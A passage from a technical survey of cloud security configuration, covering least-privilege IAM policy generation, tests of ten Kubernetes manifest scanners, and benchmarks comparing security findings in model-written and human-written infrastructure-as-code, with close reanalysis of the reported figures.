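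An assistant may also change the policy before deployment. In AWS's demonstration, the assistant Cline replaced the wildcard for buckets with a reference to the one bucket the program uses. It also replaced the region and account number in the logging permission with asterisks, which made that permission broader. The policy comparison described earlier would catch the second change if it used the generated policy as the reference.

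### Planned features and rare paths

The code shows what a program can do now, but a developer may have granted a permission for later use. One photo application in the PrivLess study let each of its 18 functions use seven face-recognition actions that no code called. The developer may have abandoned the feature or may have been about to build it, and the code would look the same in both cases.

Removing the permission until someone writes the feature is usually safer, since adding it later is a small change. This argument is weaker early in a project, when the code changes every day. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, accept that loose policies help developers move quickly at that stage and propose tightening them once there is a record of what the application does.

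Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, uses the access log instead of the code. It looks for the tightest policy that still allows every request in the log and keeps the structure of the original. In their example, an instructor gives teaching assistants access to everything in a course's bucket and then holds a practice run. All the files in the log are in the `fall` folder, so the refined policy allows access only to that folder. This suits the autumn term, but if the instructor makes a `spring` folder, the assistants won't be able to open it.

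Code analysis includes the permissions for a branch that runs once a year, but also those for branches that can never run. Logs avoid that excess but miss anything that didn't happen while they were recording. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a service that writes policies from at most 90 days of activity, so a policy generated in June could omit a permission that only the year-end accounts need. The generated policies also leave out `iam:PassRole`, which the log does not track, and individual actions on S3 files.

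A permission that appears in neither the code nor a log covering a long period is a good candidate for removal. If a permission appears in the code but not in the log, someone who knows the application has to say whether that code still matters.

### Access that the program uses but should not have

Both methods treat use as evidence of need, but a program can use permissions it doesn't need. Suppose the `report-builder` program from the previous section also reads `salaries/may.csv` because its author copied a line from another project. PrivLess would count the permission as needed, IAM Policy Autopilot would grant it, and the log would show the program using it. The comparison would show no excess permissions, even if the company never meant the program to see salaries.

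Logs can include uses of permissions that nobody should have granted. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) treats these uses as noise and attributes them to excess in the existing policy. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, which is reasonable for a practice run but less reasonable for an application that has been open to the public for months. If an attacker has been using an excess permission, a policy built from that log would preserve the attacker's access.

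The risk is greater when a language model writes the application as well as its configuration. If the model adds an unnecessary call that deletes files, a generator that reads the code will grant permission to delete them. The policy will then exactly match code that may do more than the owner asked for. A reference policy that denies all access to `salaries/` would keep the `report-builder` program from reaching it whatever the program's code contained, but someone who knows what the program is for has to write that policy.

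## Ten scanners tested on Kubernetes manifests with known faults

Krieger and colleagues planted one fault in each of 241 Kubernetes manifests and ran ten scanners on them to measure how many faults scanners miss. The best scanner covered 54% of the security recommendations tested, and the worst 24%.

### Privileges, roles and network policies

A container shares the core of its operating system with the machine it runs on, so the settings in the manifest matter a great deal for keeping a program inside its container. Many of them belong to a block called the security context:

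```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: report-builder
spec:
  containers:
    - name: app
      image: example/report-builder:1.4
      securityContext:
        privileged: true
        runAsNonRoot: true
        readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
```

The line `privileged: true` removes most of the separation between the container and the machine. An attacker who took over this program could probably take over the machine too, along with every other container on it. The next two lines make Kubernetes refuse to start the program as root, the administrator account, and prevent the program from changing the files in its own image. A manifest can also grant or remove Linux capabilities, which are separate parts of root's powers. CHOWN, for example, lets a program change who owns a file.

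Role-based access control (RBAC) governs what people and programs may do to the cluster itself. A role lists permitted actions on kinds of object, such as reading secrets, which store passwords and keys. A binding gives the role to a person or to a service account, the identity that a pod uses. RBAC resembles AWS's IAM policies, but its roles can only grant permissions, not deny them.

A network policy defines which connections a pod may accept or make. All pods in a cluster can normally connect to one another unless a policy applies to them.

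### One fault in each manifest

Krieger and colleagues drew most of the faults from eight hardening guidelines, including those of the Center for Internet Security and the US National Security Agency. They found 190 distinct recommendations in these guidelines. Many concern the programs that control the cluster, so they kept the 67 that apply to the applications running on it and added 12 from their own experience, for a total of 79.

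They then wrote 241 manifests with secure settings and broke one recommendation in each. If a recommendation could be broken in several ways, they wrote a separate manifest for each way.

A scanner got credit only if it reported the fault at the right place in the file, so unrelated warnings about the same manifest didn't count. For the pod above, that place would be `spec.containers[0].securityContext.privileged`. But a scanner that caught one variant of a fault got credit for the whole recommendation, even if it missed all the others, so the coverage figures can overstate how much a scanner catches.

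All ten scanners ran with their default settings and built-in rules. The table shows how many recommendations each one covered, with the number tested in brackets. "Other" combines exposed secrets, admission control and general policies.

| Scanner | Rules | Coverage | Pod security (33) | RBAC (26) | Network (5) | Other (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54.4% | 22 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
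| Trivy | 169 | 53.2% | 25 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Polaris | 44 | 51.9% | 23 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43.0% | 20 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Checkov | 113 | 38.0% | 18 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Terrascan | 35 | 31.6% | 16 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| KubeLinter | 63 | 30.4% | 15 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Snyk | 45 | 27.8% | 15 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| kube-score | 39 | 25.3% | 11 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Kubesec | 22 | 24.1% | 15 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### More rules, less coverage

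The results show that a scanner's rule count is a poor guide to what it will find in an application's manifest. Kubescape has six times as many rules as Polaris but covered fewer recommendations, and Snyk has one more rule than Polaris but covered about half as many recommendations. Kubescape's extra rules may still be useful, since some may check things outside the test, such as the cluster's control programs.

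Krieger and colleagues attribute Polaris's result to well-targeted rules that raise fewer spurious alerts. Their own F1 scores suggest otherwise, because F1 and recall together determine precision. Polaris has an F1 of 0.589, and if its recall equals its coverage of 0.519, then:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1)

precision = (0.589 × 0.519) / (1.038 − 0.589) = 0.68

By this calculation, about a third of the Polaris alerts counted in the test were in the wrong place. The same formula gives a precision of about 55% for Kubescape and almost exactly 100% for KICS, Trivy and Checkov. Those three would be less precise on ordinary files. The test manifests were secure apart from one planted fault, which left little for a scanner to flag wrongly.

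Every scanner was weak on access control. According to the study's text, none exceeded 40% on RBAC, but its table lists KICS as finding 12 of 26 (46%). The table is more specific and its categories add up to the published totals, so 46% is probably right. Trivy came next with 38%, and kube-score found nothing.

Six scanners, including the three main general-purpose ones, covered none of the five network recommendations. This is surprising for Checkov, which has the rule described earlier for pods without a network policy. The study doesn't explain the result, but one possible reason is the strict test of location, since a rule about a missing policy has to report its finding on some other object.

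These percentages weight every recommendation equally. A missing memory limit counts as much as a privileged container, so a scanner could reach 50% by finding mostly harmless faults or mostly dangerous ones. The faults come from published guidelines and the researchers' experience. Scanner makers read the same guidelines, so their scanners are likely to catch a smaller share of the faults that nobody has written down yet.

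### What a second scanner adds

The study does not report how many faults the ten scanners found together, but its severity data give a minimum. At least one scanner rated the severity of 61 of the 79 recommendations, and the severity analysis used only faults from the detection test. The scanners together therefore covered at least 61 recommendations (77%), compared with 43 for KICS alone.

The true total may be higher than 61, because KubeLinter gives no ratings and anything it alone found is not counted. The other tools also have fewer ratings than detections (KICS has 35 ratings and 43 detections). Up to 18 recommendations may have gone undetected by every scanner.

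Each of 17 recommendations was rated by only one scanner, so dropping a tool can leave a gap that no other tool fills. But running all ten would be tedious and would bring in Kubescape's false alarms. A team that writes its own rules for the faults it cares about can get the same coverage with less to read, though the study did not test custom rules.

### One fault, rated from "info" to "critical"

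Scanners attach a severity to each finding, and many teams block a deployment only if the severity is high enough. Krieger and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 10, on which "low" became 2.0, "medium" 6.0, "high" 8.0 and "critical" 9.5. For 20 of the 61 recommendations, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least 5 points.

The widest disagreement reported is over a container that lacks the line `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true`. Kubesec rates this as informational, 0.1 on the scale, while kube-score rates it as critical. If a team blocked everything rated high or above, the same file would pass with Kubesec and fail with kube-score.

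Part of the spread comes from converting the labels to numbers, because one step from "low" to "medium" adds four points. But a gap between "info" and "critical" would be large on any scale. Ratings for security contexts differed by 7.5 points on average, compared with 2.6 for RBAC. Ratings may agree better on RBAC partly because few tools detect those faults.

Three Kubernetes security experts also scored each fault, using a method that the US standards institute NIST published in 2010. On average, kube-score rated faults 2.5 points higher than the experts did, and Kubesec rated them 2.6 points lower. Terrascan's average was closest to theirs. The experts' scores are also judgments, and they don't take into account where a fault occurs. Letting a container write to its own files is more serious in a payment service than in a short-lived demonstration.

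### Gaps that a new rule would close

Someone could write a rule for many of the missed faults in an afternoon. Take a role with this permission:

```
rules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["secrets"]
    verbs: ["*"]
```

The asterisk lets the holder read, change and delete secrets, and a text rule can find it. Replacing it with `["get", "list"]` limits the role to reading secrets. A certificate manager may need to read secrets, but the `report-builder` pod probably doesn't. A stricter rule would flag both, and someone would have to record an exception for the certificate manager.

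Guidelines can also conflict, leaving rule writers without a clear standard. Krieger and colleagues found that one security checklist from the Kubernetes project calls for a memory limit equal to or below the amount requested, while another calls for a limit equal to or above it, and a scanner can enforce either version.

Other gaps depend on what the program does, as AWS permissions do. Containers receive a default set of Linux capabilities even if the manifest doesn't mention them, and *KubeCap* (2026) notes that many of these are unnecessary. Its method finds the program each container starts and traces it to the source code to determine which capabilities the container doesn't need. A manifest rule can require an author to drop all capabilities, but it can't determine which ones the program needs added back.

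*KubeGuard* (2025) instead gives a language model the manifests along with the running system's logs of API requests, network traffic and activity inside the containers, and the model writes or tightens roles and network policies. This could fill gaps in the two categories where scanners did worst, although, as on AWS, logs omit rare but necessary actions. *Inside Job* (2025) found that earlier tools miss most network misconfigurations, so it also combines file analysis with observation of running applications.

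Closing a security gap safely requires knowing how the application is used. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) warns that a patch can comply with every security rule and still crash other services that relied on the old setting. The patched manifest may not mention those services.

### Admission control

A file scan covers only the files it is given, while admission control applies rules inside the cluster when a manifest arrives. Each request to create or change an object goes to the cluster's API server, which identifies the sender and checks their RBAC permissions. The server then passes the request to admission controllers, which can alter or reject it before the cluster stores the object.

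Checking manifests when they reach the API server catches those that were never scanned, for instance because an engineer or a coding agent sent them straight to the cluster. It also avoids much of the trouble with variables and templates, since the API server receives final values. Some controllers add helper containers to a pod as it arrives, and checks that run afterwards cover those containers too. A controller can also look up what the cluster already contains, so it could find a network policy that another team keeps in its own repository.

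According to Krieger and colleagues, both Polaris and Kubescape can run as admission controllers, so a team can use the same tool on its files and in its cluster. Kubernetes also has a built-in check, Pod Security admission, with three levels. Privileged allows everything, Baseline blocks well-known dangers such as privileged containers, and Restricted also demands protective settings such as `runAsNonRoot`. An owner turns the check on with a label on a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster:

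```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: reports
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
```

With this label, the cluster would reject the `report-builder` pod. None of the ten scanners tested reported a namespace that lacked such labels. A short rule could detect this, and it would be more useful than most new rules because a single label blocks a whole group of faults.

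The built-in check's `enforce` label applies only to pods, but people usually create pods through a Deployment, an object that starts pods and replaces them when they fail. The cluster accepts a faulty Deployment and then rejects all its pods, so the command to create it appears to succeed but nothing runs.

Pod Security admission doesn't cover roles or network policies, which need a separate controller with its own rules. Anyone who can edit a namespace can change the label that sets its security level, so a model that writes the namespace's manifest can choose a weaker level. A developer who learns of a fault only at deployment loses time that a file scan would have saved. GoLinuxCloud's *Scan Kubernetes YAML with Kubesec and KubeLinter* therefore treats a manifest scan as an early gate but advises against making it the only one. Trecek (2026), a research paper from the SANS training institute,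 likewise recommends continuously checking both the code and the state of the cluster.

### Manifests written by models

People planted the faults in the Krieger test, and a language model may make different ones. In *Does Generative AI Generate Smells Related to Container Orchestration?*, Zhang, Meredith and colleagues (2024) scanned manifests that ChatGPT had written for users in July and August 2023. The abstract reports at least one fault in 35.8% of 98 manifests, while the results table gives 46.3% of 95. The most common fault was setting no processor or memory limits. They used only one scanner, KubeLinter, which covered 30% of the recommendations in the later test, so the manifests it passed may have had many other faults.

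The most informative recent test is *Manifest Test Assessment* (2026), which covers 16 models available by May 2026. Each model had to write a manifest for the web server nginx. One prompt asked for nothing more, another asked for a configuration suitable for production, and another asked for a secured and hardened one. The tester then deployed every result on a small cluster and graded it against the Pod Security levels:

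| Prompt | Worked on the cluster, of 16 | Met Restricted, of 16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Hardened | 13 | 13 | 11 |

With the basic prompt, 14 models wrote no security context at all. Scanners can easily detect this omission, which falls in the category they covered best. A team whose model tends to leave out protective settings might therefore get more from a scan than the overall coverage figures suggest. Results with the hardened prompt show that most of the models could produce the right settings but left them out unless asked.

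Half of the production manifests failed, often because the security settings conflicted with the program. The standard nginx image starts as root and changes the owner of some folders, which requires the CHOWN capability. Several models removed all capabilities, or all except an unrelated one, and the server crashed. In its hardened manifest, GPT 5.4 got every security setting right and directed traffic to port 8080, but it never configured nginx to listen there. A scanner that checks security settings would find no fault in that file.

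Gemini 3 Flash avoided the conflict by choosing a version of nginx built to run without root. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 added namespace labels at the Restricted level. These labels turned on the protection that the ten scanners had failed to flag as missing.

The test covers one very common program and gives one result per model and prompt, so small differences between models mean little. The grading is also inconsistent. One model lost the top grade for adding the NET_BIND_SERVICE capability, which the Restricted profile permits and other models added without penalty. The tester didn't run scanners on the manifests, so the scanners' recall on model-written Kubernetes files remains unmeasured.

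Scanners can also shape what a model writes. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on manifests that had passed a series of checks, including Checkov and Trivy. The model's manifests then passed the same checks on 183 of 200 new tasks (91.5%). Most of the remaining errors broke the format that Kubernetes requires, for example by putting a field in the wrong place. The pass rate is weaker evidence of security, because only a minimal set of critical scanner rules could fail a manifest. A stricter prompt and a higher limit on answer length had already raised the pass rate from 82% to 91% without further training.

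### A detector trained on scanner findings

Scanner findings can also be used to train a detector. Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, collected Kubernetes files from GitHub and scanned them with Snyk, kube-score and Datree. They used anything flagged by at least one tool as an example of a fault, and the rest as examples of safe configuration. To get more faulty examples, they deleted protective settings or inserted dangerous ones, and kept the altered objects only if one of the tools flagged them.

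The best model, based on Meta's Llama 3, reached 99.8% precision and 99.9% recall on this data. Those figures measure how well the model reproduces the scanners' verdicts. If all three tools miss a fault, the training data present it as safe, and a model that learns to ignore it scores higher. Likewise, a false alarm from one tool becomes a fault for the model to learn.

The test by Krieger and colleagues suggests how much this detector could inherit. Snyk covered 22 of the 79 recommendations and kube-score 20, so together they covered at most 42. On RBAC, Snyk covered 5 of 26 and kube-score none. Datree was not in that test and may fill some of the gaps. Ghorab and Saied report that their model missed more faults in roles than elsewhere and was less precise on network policies.

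They also ran the model on 2,097 files kept out of its training. It reported 3,209 faults, compared with 1,686 for the three tools together after the researchers had removed duplicates. They conclude that the model finds complex faults that rules miss, but they describe no manual check of the additional reports. Suppose that the model found everything the tools did:

1,686 / 3,209 = 53%

Based on the count alone, 53% could be the model's precision, if all the extra reports are wrong, or the combined recall of the three tools, if they are all correct.

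An earlier project did check some of its extra reports. In *GenKubeSec*, Malul, Meidan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on labels from Checkov, KubeLinter and Terrascan, and acknowledged that those labels could miss faults. An expert reviewed detections that the labels counted as wrong and found that more than 83% were correct. A model can therefore learn something beyond the rules of the scanners that labelled its training data. But reviewing the extra reports can't reveal faults that both the model and the scanners missed.

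## Twelve model configurations compared with human-written templates

Scanners report many findings in configuration written by people as well as by language models. GenIaC-SecBench, a benchmark that Animesh Shaw published in August 2026 with the paper *Compared to What?*, runs the same three scanners on both. The model-written files had about three and a half times as many findings per resource as the human-written ones. It is less clear how much more dangerous they are, because about half of the tasks asked for something insecure and many of the findings concern minor settings.

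### One hundred tasks and 1,196 files

The 100 tasks are short descriptions in ordinary language. Sixty are simple and involve a single cloud service, while 40 are complex and combine networks, permissions, data storage and monitoring. They cover AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and the required output is Terraform, CloudFormation, Kubernetes manifests or ARM templates (Azure's own format).

Nine models from six companies attempted the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in three modes and GPT-5 in two, which makes 12 configurations. The other models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models that run on a local machine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

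The standing instructions told each model to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code without commentary, but did not mention security. Each model got one attempt per task and never saw the scanners' results. Four answers to complex tasks exceeded the maximum length, which left 1,196 files. Checkov, Trivy and KICS reported 38,803 findings in those files. Shaw then ran the same scanners, with the same settings, on 634 human-written templates.

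### Counting findings per resource

A file with 50 resources gives a scanner more to flag than a file with two, so Shaw divides the findings from all three scanners by the number of resources in the file. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 had the fewest findings of any model, but only because it wrote almost no usable configuration, and it had the most findings per resource.

Even this rate depends on the size of the file. Human-written files with one resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, compared with 1.10 for files with 20 or more. One likely reason is that Terraform often puts the settings of one object into separate resources. Suppose that a file declares a bare bucket and gets six findings. The author then adds encryption, versioning and a public-access block as three more resources, which clears three findings and attracts no new ones:

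before: 6 findings / 1 resource = 6.0

after: 3 findings / 4 resources = 0.75

The number of findings has halved, but the rate has fallen by seven-eighths.

The human files averaged 5.31 resources, while the models' answers to complex tasks averaged about 50. Ignoring this difference in size would make the models look better than they should. On complex tasks, for example, the median rate for Opus 4.6 was 0.68, below the human median of 1.00. Shaw therefore compares files only with others of similar size.

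### The gap at each file size

At equal size, the model-written files had 3.50 times the human rate overall. The 12 configurations ranged from 3.21 to 3.87 times. The ratio varied much more with the size of the file:

| Resources in the file | Model rate / human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not significant) |

In the largest files, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The overall ratio of 3.50 is higher than every ratio in the table except the one for files with one resource, so it depends heavily on those files.

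Shaw argues that these small files deserve more attention than they get, because a reviewer is likely to glance at a five-line bucket definition and approve it. That is sensible advice, but 4.9 is probably the least reliable number in the table. The resource counter worked best on Terraform and undercounted resources in other formats. It found an average of 0.90 resources per file in the models' CloudFormation, compared with about seven in the human JSON and YAML files. If it counts five resources as one, it puts the file in the wrong size group and makes its rate five times too high.

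| Format of model-written files | Findings per counted resource | Resources counted per file | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 29.11 | 1.15 | 120 |
| CloudFormation | 18.66 | 0.90 | 120 |
| Terraform | 4.60 | 23.17 | 836 |
| ARM | 3.23 | 2.31 | 120 |

Shaw warns readers not to compare formats for this reason, but the miscounts can also distort the size-matched ratios. The overall comparison used 999 files. Only 956 of the 1,196 files are Terraform or ARM, so at least 43 of the 999 must come from the two formats with inflated rates. Most of those would fall into the smallest size groups.

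The evidence of a gap is firmer for Terraform alone. The models' Terraform files averaged 4.60 findings per resource, while the human-written files averaged 2.75, a ratio of 1.7. The models' files also had about ten times as many resources, which should have lowered their rate, so the gap is probably wider between files of equal size. The paper gives no size-matched ratio for Terraform alone.

Shaw concludes from the narrow range across configurations that switching to another leading model would not help much, but other results in the paper point to larger differences. On simple tasks, GPT-4o had a median of 6.88 findings per resource, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had 3.00. In a regression on the same data, the configurations' rates ranged from 0.73 to 4.64 times that of Opus 4.6 in its standard mode, and Phi-3 had the highest.

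### Extended thinking and step-by-step prompts

Opus 4.6 attempted the tasks in its standard mode, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking. The last is a setting that lets the model work through a problem in a separate stretch of text before it answers. On the simple tasks, the modes compared as follows:

| Comparison | Change in findings per resource | Significant |
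|---|---|---|
| Standard to step-by-step prompt | −1.3% | no |
| Standard to extended thinking | −13.2% | yes |
| Step-by-step prompt to extended thinking | −12.0% | yes |

Extended thinking gave similar reductions on the complex tasks, but there were about half as many pairs of files, and none of the reductions was significant. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort lowered its rate by 10.2% on simple tasks and raised it by 2.0% on complex ones, but neither change was significant.

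A reduction of 13.2% would lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3.0. Shaw suggests that the effect is small because the model hardly used the setting. The model used a median of 29 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning on a simple task, about 3% of the length of a typical answer to such a task, and 151 on a complex one, less than 1% of the length of a typical answer.

Even the 13.2% is uncertain. Extended thinking required a higher temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and this may account for part of the change. Shaw also compared all 66 pairs of configurations, using a stricter threshold to allow for so many tests, and found no significant differences between the three Opus modes. In the regression, however, the step-by-step prompt's rate was 27% below that of the standard mode, a difference that was just significant. Shaw's advice that such a prompt brings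 no measurable benefit is therefore stronger than the data support.

### Tasks that asked for an insecure setting

One task asks for a virtual machine with a public address and an open SSH port. A model that opens port 22 has followed the request, and the scanner reports a finding anyway. The first version of the paper had described the tasks as specifying only a function. Lokesh Chauhan, who develops a tool for checking model-written repairs, audited the released files and found that most tasks also specified a security state, either insecure or protective. Shaw confirmed this, corrected the paper and published both classifications:

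| What the task asks for | Tasks (Shaw) | Ratio to human rate (Shaw) | Tasks (Chauhan) | Ratio to human rate (Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 52 | 3.72 | 49 | 3.73 |
| A protective state | 33 | 2.39 | 41 | 3.38 |
| Only a function | 15 | 4.01 | 10 | 2.50 |
| All tasks | 100 | 3.50 | 100 | 3.50 |

The tasks that ask only for a function matter most to a team that wants to know what a model does when nobody mentions security. But one classification puts only 149 files in this group and the other only 103, spread over 12 configurations, and the ratios differ widely. The two classifications agree on 75 of the 100 tasks. They differ mainly on complex tasks that ask for both tighter and looser security, such as private database connections and a public load balancer. Shaw therefore makes no claim about the models' default behavior.

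The tasks that ask for an insecure state don't explain the whole gap. Without them, every configuration still exceeds the human rate, by 2.40 to 3.87 times in Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 times in Chauhan's.

Among the simple tasks, those that ask for an insecure state produced 73.2% of the findings by Shaw's classification and 84.1% by Chauhan's. These percentages are upper limits on the share of findings that come from following an insecure request, because both people classified tasks rather than individual findings. For example, a virtual machine with a requested open port may also have an unencrypted disk and no monitoring, which the user didn't request.

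A model can also carry out a risky request and warn the user. Firouzi and colleagues wrote 89 requests likely to lead to insecure Ansible or Puppet scripts, such as one to encrypt passwords with the outdated algorithm SHA1. Of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 7% were fully secure. Gemini gave an insecure script with a warning in 37% of cases and GPT-4o in 17%. Shaw instructed the models not to add commentary, so the benchmark could not record whether they would have warned the user.

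The mistake in the first version went unnoticed because every number in it was right. A program had calculated the numbers from the data, but nobody had tested the written description of the tasks. Shaw has since added a program that compares such statements with the data. It also catches a second error, a wrong count of the companies behind the models. An abstract of the paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, still lists four companies instead of six.

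### Where the human files came from

According to the dataset's page, *GenIaC SecBench*, the 634 human files come from three public repositories. One holds sample CloudFormation templates for AWS. Another belongs to *IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models with 458 AWS tasks, each with a correct Terraform configuration as a reference answer. The third, `iac-model-evaluation`, also appears to exist for testing models. The human baseline therefore consists largely of examples and reference answers, not configurations that companies run.

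This could bias the comparison either way. Someone writing an example may leave out logging and backups to keep it short, or take extra care because others will copy it. Shaw does not claim to know which effect is stronger. The choice of cloud may also make the models look worse. At least two of the three repositories cover only AWS, while the models also wrote files for Azure and Google Cloud. Verdet and colleagues found that human-written projects for those two clouds passed fewer Checkov checks than AWS projects.

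Many files on both sides would not deploy as written. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 59% of the reference scripts in IaC-Eval completed `terraform plan`. Kon and colleagues had tested these scripts, so later changes to Terraform or AWS may explain some of the failures. Only 27% to 35% of the files by leading models in Shaw's benchmark passed validation. A fault in a file that doesn't deploy can't expose anything until someone repairs the file, and the repair may also change the fault.

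The choice of human files can determine the result. Shaw removed only files that were not infrastructure as code. The benchmark *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same three repositories but kept only templates that passed Checkov and a syntax checker. If Shaw had used that selection, the human files would have had no Checkov findings.

A better control would compare people and models on the same tasks, and IaC-Eval has a human answer for each of its tasks. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, gave all 458 tasks to 11 models and scanned the results with Checkov. They used the human answers to check whether the models had included the right resources, but did not report Checkov's findings for those answers. Scanning the human answers would take little effort and remove one of the main weaknesses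 of the human baseline.

### From findings to harm

Adding up the findings of three scanners can count the same fault more than once. In one file by Opus 4.6, for example, both Checkov and KICS report that a bucket has no access logging. Counting faults repeatedly gives more weight to those that several scanners detect. It does not necessarily inflate the ratio, because Shaw counts the human files in the same way.

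The same file shows how much findings differ in importance, even though each adds one to the count. According to *GenIaC SecBench*, KICS reports that a network ACL in it admits remote desktop traffic from anywhere, which could help an attacker if the security groups behind it are also open. Checkov reports that the bucket does not copy its contents to another region and that a database has performance monitoring switched off. The copy would protect against the loss of a region but costs extra, and few owners would call missing performance monitoring a security fault.

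Shaw sorted the findings into categories based on the benchmarks of the Center for Internet Security:

| Category | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | 4,554 | 12% |
| Identity and access | 2,849 | 7% |
| Logging and monitoring | 2,149 | 6% |
| Encryption | 2,140 | 6% |
| Other | 27,111 | 70% |

Most of the "other" findings come from Checkov rules that match no category. The sorting is also rough. In the dataset, a rule requiring a network's default security group to block all traffic is under "other", and a rule about encrypting a firewall's configuration is under identity and access.

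Trivy and KICS findings have severity ratings, but Checkov provides them only to paying customers. Of the 24,786 rated findings, 18% are critical or high and 50% are low or informational. Shaw breaks these ratings down by model but gives none for the human-written files. The ratio for serious faults may therefore be higher or lower than 3.50.

Hase and colleagues did have Checkov's severity ratings, which put 72% to 77% of each model's failed checks at low or informational, 7% to 11% at high, and none at critical. They add that someone still has to analyze the failed checks to establish the actual risk. The newer models they tested tended to declare more kinds of resources and fail more checks in total, but the mix of severities stayed much the same. A high count can therefore mean that a model wrote more configuration rather than worse configuration.

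It is also unclear whether models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Shaw writes that open network rules and overly broad roles are the main problems in both, but bases the claim about people on an earlier catalogue of faults, not on the 634 files. Verdet and colleagues found that encryption and logging were among the weakest areas in the human-written AWS projects they scanned. Their result isn't comparable with Shaw's because they calculated the share of checks that failed in each category, while Shaw counted findings, which rise with the number of rules and resources in a category. The dataset includes the scan results for the human files, so other researchers could make the comparison directly.

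### Three experts and 18 tasks

Three cloud security practitioners independently scored 18 of the tasks on four criteria. One was whether the task posed a meaningful security decision. Shaw measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 53% of the time, kappa is (0.53 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.06. The practitioners' kappa for the security criterion was 0.059. They agreed somewhat more on whether a task was realistic (0.391).

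Shaw concludes that experienced engineers do not agree on which tasks involve a real security decision. Fleiss' kappa may exaggerate their disagreement, because they scored this criterion from 1 to 5 and kappa counts the difference between 4 and 5 the same as the difference between 1 and 5. Kappa can also be low when nearly every task gets the same score, because chance agreement is then high. With only 18 tasks, a few different scores could change the result considerably.

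The practitioners judged tasks rather than finished files, so the low kappa doesn't mean they would disagree about a particular open port. Two reviewers working with Firouzi and colleagues reached a two-rater kappa of 0.89 when they sorted 430 scripts into nine defined types of fault. Agreeing is easier with a list of named faults, partly because the list settles hard cases in advance, such as whether listening on `0.0.0.0` is always a fault.

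### Faults that produce no finding

The benchmark counts only what the scanners reported. Shaw acknowledges that a file with no findings from the three sets of rules may still contain faults. Some zeros in early versions of the data came from programming errors. One error discarded a scanner's reports for every configuration with a period in its name, and another recorded one scanner's findings as zero for ten of the 12 configurations. Shaw found and corrected both, but notes that the wrong numbers had looked reasonable.

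No published study appears to measure how many real faults scanners miss in configuration written by language models. Hase and colleagues counted failed checks and left out files that Checkov could not parse. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how well generated templates complied with security policies. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) uses Checkov and Trivy results as its main criterion. Krieger and colleagues measured coverage, but on faults that researchers had planted in their own manifests. The closest work on model-written configuration is *TerraProbe* (2026), which studies repairs that pass Checkov's checks without removing the fault, but it covers changes to existing files, not new ones.

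Research on ordinary application code shows how such a measurement could work. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses BaxBench, a benchmark that tests model-written applications by attacking them. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, whether or not any scanner has a rule for it. The code scanner Semgrep had flagged only 32.4% of the successfully attacked applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. That figure does not apply to Terraform, where many faults are settings that a rule can check directly, but it shows how much a scanner can miss.

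For configuration, researchers could deploy model-written files in an isolated cloud account, use AWS's policy and reachability analyses to find out what outsiders can do, and compare that with what each task intended. IaC-Eval records part of that intent in a specification for each task, which a program checks against the Terraform plan. But in one example, Kon and colleagues check only that the access role exists and that its policy is not empty. To measure what scanners miss, someone would have to add to each task a statement of who should be able to reach the system and what they may do there.

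## Checkov and Trivy verdicts on the same model-written Terraform

Two scanners can disagree about most of the same files, which matters to a team that needs a pass-or-fail verdict on each file before deployment. When Claude Opus 4 wrote Terraform with detailed security instructions, 92.5% of its valid files passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. The scanners have different rules, and the study also set a different standard for passing each one.

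### Seventeen tasks and 510 files per model

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* tested seven models on 17 AWS tasks from IaC-Eval, covering storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Three were large commercial models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the other four were smaller open models that the researchers ran themselves.

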